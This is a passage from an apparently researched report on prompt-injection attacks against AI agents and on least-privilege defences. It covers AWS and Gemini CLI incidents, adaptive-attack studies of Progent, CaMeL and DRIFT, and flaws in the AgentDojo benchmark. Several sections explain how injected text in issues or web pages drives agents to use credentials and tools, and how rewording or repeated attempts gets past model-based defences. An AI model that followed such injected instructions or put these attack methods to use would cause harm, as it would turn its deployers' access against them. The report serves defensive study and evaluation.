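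The June notice about the first flaw, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), advises customers who can't upgrade to install only from a fixed list of packages. The July notice, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), tells them not to pass the helper any untrusted or model-generated input. That advice matters because an agent may take a package name from a web page or a project file that a stranger wrote.

Upgrading closes this way in, but the credentials are still there. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code in the virtual machine can obtain them, whatever the network setting. Code Interpreter exists to run code that a model has written, so a customer has to assume that an injected instruction can use every right the role has. AWS advises giving the role no more rights than the users who can start the agent, but an injected instruction could still use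 all the rights those users have. BeyondTrust gives stricter advice, which is to attach no role when the code needs no access to AWS, as with the refund chart, and a tightly limited one when it does.

### A public issue and a Google Cloud project

The Gemini CLI case started with an injected instruction. Gemini CLI is Google's open-source coding agent, and Google also used it to sort the issues filed about it on GitHub, where anyone can file one. An automated workflow started the agent on a temporary machine for each new issue, with approval of tool calls switched off because nobody was there to give it. In August 2026, Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* described three faults in this setup that together could have let someone who filed an issue take control of a Google Cloud project.

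- **The tool list had no effect.** The workflow was supposed to let the agent read files and run one harmless command. But it stated this under an old setting name that current versions of Gemini CLI ignored. Finding no list, the program allowed every tool, including any command at all.
- **A credentials file was within reach.** The workflow logged in to Google Cloud and left the file it used for this on the machine where the agent ran.
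- **The account had too many rights.** It could impersonate any other service account in the project, including one with Editor rights, which allow changes to almost everything there.

Google had already tried to fix the first fault. SecurityWeek reports that version 0.39.1, released on 24 April, made Gemini CLI apply tool lists even with approvals switched off, after Pillar found an earlier attack on the same kind of workflow. The update covered only the new setting names, and the workflow still used an old name. If Gemini CLI had refused to start with an unrecognised setting, the first run would have exposed the mistake. Instead, the workflow sorted issues as usual, and its configuration file appeared to contain a strict tool list.

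The third fault was also in the set-up script that Google offered for connecting such workflows to Google Cloud, so other organisations that followed the instructions may have granted the same excessive right.

Pillar demonstrated the full attack on a copy of the workflow, after relaxing the system prompt so that the agent would reliably try the command. The test therefore confirms that nothing outside the model would have stopped the attack, but it does not show how often Gemini would have obeyed the instruction under the real prompt. Pillar, which sells security for AI agents, argues that a determined attacker would eventually have found wording that worked.

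Google accepted the report on 11 June 2026 and had made its main changes by 17 June. It tightened the limits on tools, hid the credentials file from the agent, and changed the set-up script so that the account can no longer impersonate others across the project. Google told Pillar that the affected project was a dedicated sandbox for sorting Gemini CLI issues, which would have confined the damage to that project. Other organisations that used the script may not have kept their workflows in a separate project. For them, restricting the account's permissions is probably the most valuable of the three changes, because it still limits the damage if a tool list fails again.

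## How far least privilege reduces the damage in tests

Recent models resist far more injected instructions than those of 2024, but they still follow some. If they ignored them all, a company could safely give its assistant broad rights. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In the paper's own harder test, the most robust of seven models, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 66% of attacks at the largest attack budget and 87% at about half that budget.

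A commercial product would probably resist more attacks. The Google DeepMind researchers switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. The attacker's goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, which look less suspicious than a request to steal money. But resistance depends partly on the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted more than 96% of attacks from weaker models within the smaller budget, so its resistance can fall as attackers improve, even if the model stays the same.

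Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted only 1% of attacks at the largest budget. A company that switched its assistant to one of them to save money would lose nearly all the protection that came from the model, but a read-only credential would still block writes.

### Why fixed test sets flatter defences

A fixed test set contains attacks written before the defence existed. A defence can pass by recognising their wording, which a real attacker would change after the first failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences. Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against two defences that rely on prompt wording from as low as 1% to above 95%. They warn against using these results to rank the defences, because they tested each one on the benchmarks its designers had used.

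Other researchers have found smaller gaps. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used a small Qwen model as the agent, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases, since the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 they had picked as vulnerable.

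Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found the same with their own defence, in which a second model rewrites each tool result to remove instructions. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo's fixed set. But on the Slack tasks, a more deceptive set of prewritten attacks succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and adaptive attacks succeeded in another 17.5%. The researchers concluded that existing benchmarks are too easy.

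A fixed set of attacks can also make a useless defence look effective, if the model already ignores those attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that agent will show an attack success rate close to zero.

### Adaptive tests of least-privilege designs

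The defences in those retests mostly work by recognising or resisting malicious text. Designs that limit tool calls have had fewer adaptive tests. Progent, ScopeGate and Uchibeke's check largely withstood tests by their own designers. The studies of MiniScope and Shavit's intent graph included no adaptive attacks.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, repeated the Progent test with a much weaker agent, Qwen2.5-7B. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, for 160 attack cases, and ran all of them three times. Average attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2% under the fixed attack and was 2.6% under their one adaptive attack.

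The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, so it was probably weak, as the researchers concede. In the office workspace, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so the comparison is based on only the other 112 cases.

Ma and colleagues ran the broadest test, covering ten defences and five main models. Four of the defences, Progent, CaMeL, DRIFT and ROPE, restrict what the agent may do. Like Progent, DRIFT derives rules from the user's request, but it also has a model judge whether new instructions conflict with the task. ROPE accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user.

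With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 7.7% against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT. They succeeded 28.0% of the time against PIGuard, a detector that had stopped every fixed attack. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

These results are encouraging, but Ma and colleagues allowed only six revisions of each attack, whereas Kurakin and colleagues allowed up to 320 attempts per scenario. Some of the AutoDojo researchers also helped build ROPE and DRIFT. A patient attacker might succeed against Progent considerably more often than 7.7% of the time, and the published tests don't provide a good estimate of how much more often.

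### How a rule in code fails

An attacker can reword an injection to get past a detector that classifies text. New wording can also make the model more likely to attempt a forbidden call, but it can't get that call past a per-call check, which examines the call itself. According to Ma and colleagues, rewording therefore has no effect on CaMeL or ROPE as long as their policies are correctly specified. DRIFT, which relies partly on a model's judgement while the agent runs, was more vulnerable. Adaptive attacks more than doubled the success rate against it on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 3.9% to 9.0%.

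Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to get past a model's own resistance, but a fixed rule blocks a forbidden call however many times it is tried. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate would reach about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so the model evidently resists some attacks consistently. Even so, the 63.0% figure matters more than the 4.7% figure when an attacker can send a hundred emails.

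ScopeGate applies its rules consistently, which helps the attacker when a rule is wrong. Its early version would have accepted the same invalid payment every time until someone fixed the rule. An attacker can also try to reach the goal using only permitted calls. Narisetty and colleagues did not test such attacks, which they name as the next experiment. For a support assistant with a general email tool, these attacks are probably a more serious problem than a wrong rule.

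Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of defence on a different problem, protecting secrets that developers had put in the system prompt. Every defence that relied on the model eventually leaked them. A filter in code that searched each reply for text from the system prompt leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring also searched for exact text, so a reworded secret would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

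The clearest contrary result comes from the benchmark in which an agent does everything through one command-line tool. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and a control modelled on CaMeL for it and tested each on five models, with 200 cases per combination. In nine of the ten comparisons, the confidence interval for attack success overlapped the undefended agent's. Progent also cut utility by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which they measured it.

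Nguyen and colleagues limit this conclusion to their own adaptations, and a better version of either design might do well. The result is not surprising, though, because a command line offers few of the differences between tools and arguments that these designs rely on. There is little reason to expect Progent's AgentDojo results to carry over to an agent with a command line.

### The results side by side

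The table covers AgentDojo tests in which the agent ran with the defence in place. "Utility" means legitimate tasks completed with no attack present, except where noted.

| Design and tester | Agent's model | Attack type | Attack success, before and after | Utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter, Shavit | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Fixed | 45.7% → 6.5% | 67.1% → 69.7% |
| Tool filter, Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | Fixed | 57.7% → 6.8% | 83.0% → 73.1% |
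| Progent, Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o (August 2024) | Fixed | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1%, under attack |
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | Fixed | 152 cases → 0 | 84.3% → 50.0% |
| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Adaptive | Not measured → 2.6% | 45.2% (fixed attack) → 25.8%, under attack |
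| Progent, Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive | 52.4% → 7.7% | Loss of at most 7 points |
| DRIFT, Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive | 52.4% → 6.4% | Loss of 18 points |

The change within a row is more informative than the difference between two rows. Even for GPT-4o alone, the attack success rate without a defense is 39.9%, 45.7% or 57.7% in different rows, because the testers used different versions of the model and different selections of cases. The table leaves out Shavit's results for the intent graph because they come from replaying old runs. The command-line results are also separate because the tasks and tools are different.

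Progent's effect on utility varies more between testers than its effect on attacks. Its designers found almost no loss, Ma and colleagues found a loss of up to 7 percentage points, and Yu and colleagues found about 17 in their rerun on banking tasks. Narisetty and colleagues found a loss of 18 points under attack and about 15 times as many model calls per task. They had the same small model write the policies, which probably explains part of the loss. A company considering Progent should measure utility with its own model and tasks before relying on any of these numbers.

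CaMeL's figures suggest that it reduces task completion less when the agent uses a better model. With GPT-4o, it completed 54.5% of tasks under attack, according to the published results that Bhagwatkar and colleagues reproduce. With the reasoning model o3, it completed 77%, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

### The dispute over the tool filter

AgentDojo's tool filter is the simplest of these designs. A model reads the user's request and picks the tools needed to fulfill it, and the application removes the rest before the agent starts. Shi and colleagues found that the filter stopped fewer attacks than Progent and reduced utility more. They blame its coarseness, since a filter that ignores arguments must either remove a tool or leave it fully open. Shavit re-scored AgentDojo's published runs, found 6.5% attack success with no loss of utility,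 and called the filter a strong baseline.

The two papers mostly disagree about what standard to use for judging attack success rates. A rate of 6.5% looks poor compared with Progent's 1.0% but good compared with the undefended agent's 45.7%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report 6.8%, which supports Shavit's measurement.

The results differ on whether filtering reduces utility. The filtered agents in the table completed similar shares of tasks, 69.7% and 73.1%, but the undefended agents completed 67.1% and 83.0%. So whether the filter appears to reduce utility depends mainly on how well the agent did without it. Shavit's runs used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Shi and colleagues used the August version. An agent that already fails a third of its tasks has fewer successes to lose when the filter removes a useful tool, and a shorter tool list may confuse it less.

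If this explanation is right, the filter will reduce utility more for stronger agents, unless stronger models also choose better lists. Chance may also account for some of the difference. Shavit's comparison covers 76 tasks, and the 95% interval for the undefended agent's utility runs from 56.6% to 77.6%, so the comparison can't rule out a loss of several points.

Shi and colleagues also left out two of the benchmark's attacker goals, which only steer the agent towards a different hotel, and corrected by hand the scoring of a Slack goal that AgentDojo counted as achieved even when Progent had blocked the call. Neither change seems to bias the comparison against the filter. Removing tools would do little to prevent a biased hotel recommendation, so leaving those goals out should have improved the filter's score as well.

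None of these comparisons used adaptive attacks. The filter sets the list of tools before the agent reads any outside text, so planted text can't add tools to it, but an attacker can still aim for anything the listed tools allow. The filter is an easy first step that blocked most of the attacks that otherwise succeeded in these tests. Argument checks are worth adding next for any remaining tools that can do harm.

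### Criticisms of AgentDojo

Because so much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, its faults affect the results for every design in the table. Bhagwatkar and colleagues identify two that distort utility scores. In some cases the attack text replaces information the task needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill the user wants to pay. An agent that ignores the attack still can't pay the bill, so the benchmark records a failure unrelated to security.

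The second fault is rigid scoring. In one task, the agent must summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. AgentDojo checks that the colleague has exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the summary and a second message fails. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed problems of both kinds, the undefended agent's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Published figures for utility under attack are therefore probably too low, though not necessarily by the same amount for each defence.

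AgentDojo's tasks are also short, averaging three steps according to *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with longer tasks. A model can foresee most of what such a task needs, which favours any design that sets its rules at the start. An assistant that works for an hour across several applications would need more changes to its policy, and each change could lead to a mistaken approval or a blocked task.

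A single success rate also hides large differences between tasks. Ma and colleagues grouped the user tasks by how much the request left to outside text. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a text said, such as everything on a to-do list, and 63.9% and 43.3% of the time for the two more precise kinds of request. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE in place, the rate was at most 11% in every group. However, on many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only read-only tools, which would presumably also stop the agent from doing the legitimate jobs the user wanted done.

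The second benchmark in the Progent study, Agent Security Bench, has a more basic problem. It adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent did not choose them, and counts any use of those tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, attack success against an undefended agent fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Progent reduced attack success on this benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%. Since its starting figure is close to 73.6%, much of that reduction may come from blocking attacks that worked only because the benchmark added the attacker's tools.

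### Attack success and damage

Attack success rates give every successful attack the same weight, whether it adds a calendar entry or empties a bank account. What a company loses depends on two other numbers as well:

expected loss = attempts × attack success rate × average loss per successful attack

Suppose attackers plant 100 fraudulent refund requests in a support desk's tickets, each for the largest amount the tool allows. The table compares a detector that stops most of the attacks with a limit in code that caps each refund but stops none of the attacks.

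| Design | Attack success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Detector | 1% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Refund limit of $50 | 40% | $50 | $2,000 |

The limit produces the smallest loss in this example, but a test might not show it. The limit would appear useless if the attacker's goal in the test were a $50 refund, and perfect if the goal were a $5,000 refund. A benchmark in the style of AgentDojo can therefore greatly understate or overstate the value of a narrow permission, depending on which goals its designers chose. The example also leaves out that the limit requires someone to approve larger refunds by hand.

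Few studies measure how much damage each successful attack does. Shavit comes closest by separately counting attacks at the harmful step. The separate count matters because 22% of the first malicious calls that the full set of checks flagged were only lookups, such as an email search. Shavit added this count after seeing how the exemption for lookups affected the original measure, and reports both. The added count still gives a stray message the same weight as a large payment.

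Deep and colleagues scored each leak from 0 to 1, with most of the weight on the three secrets. Leaks eventually scored at least 0.9 against each of several prompt-based defences. Combining the defences, without the output filter, reduced the worst damage but did not stop the leaks. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 still leaked something, and none scored above 0.1. Similar scores would be useful for tool calls, where the weights could reflect the money moved or the number of records exposed.

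Public figures from real deployments mostly don't show whether narrow rights reduce losses. Anthropic's numbers cover how people respond to permission prompts, OWASP used incidents to rank types of risk, and the 290 reports of damaged files leave out every case in which a limit worked. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to know how many attacks reached agents with broad rights and agents with narrow rights, and how much damage the attacks did in each group.

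The flaws researchers found in ServiceNow's agents and Google's Dialogflow CX show what an attacker could have reached, which is useful for designing limits, but these public cases don't show how often attackers try either. A company can collect some of the missing data itself by logging every call its checks block, along with the amount of money or number of records involved.
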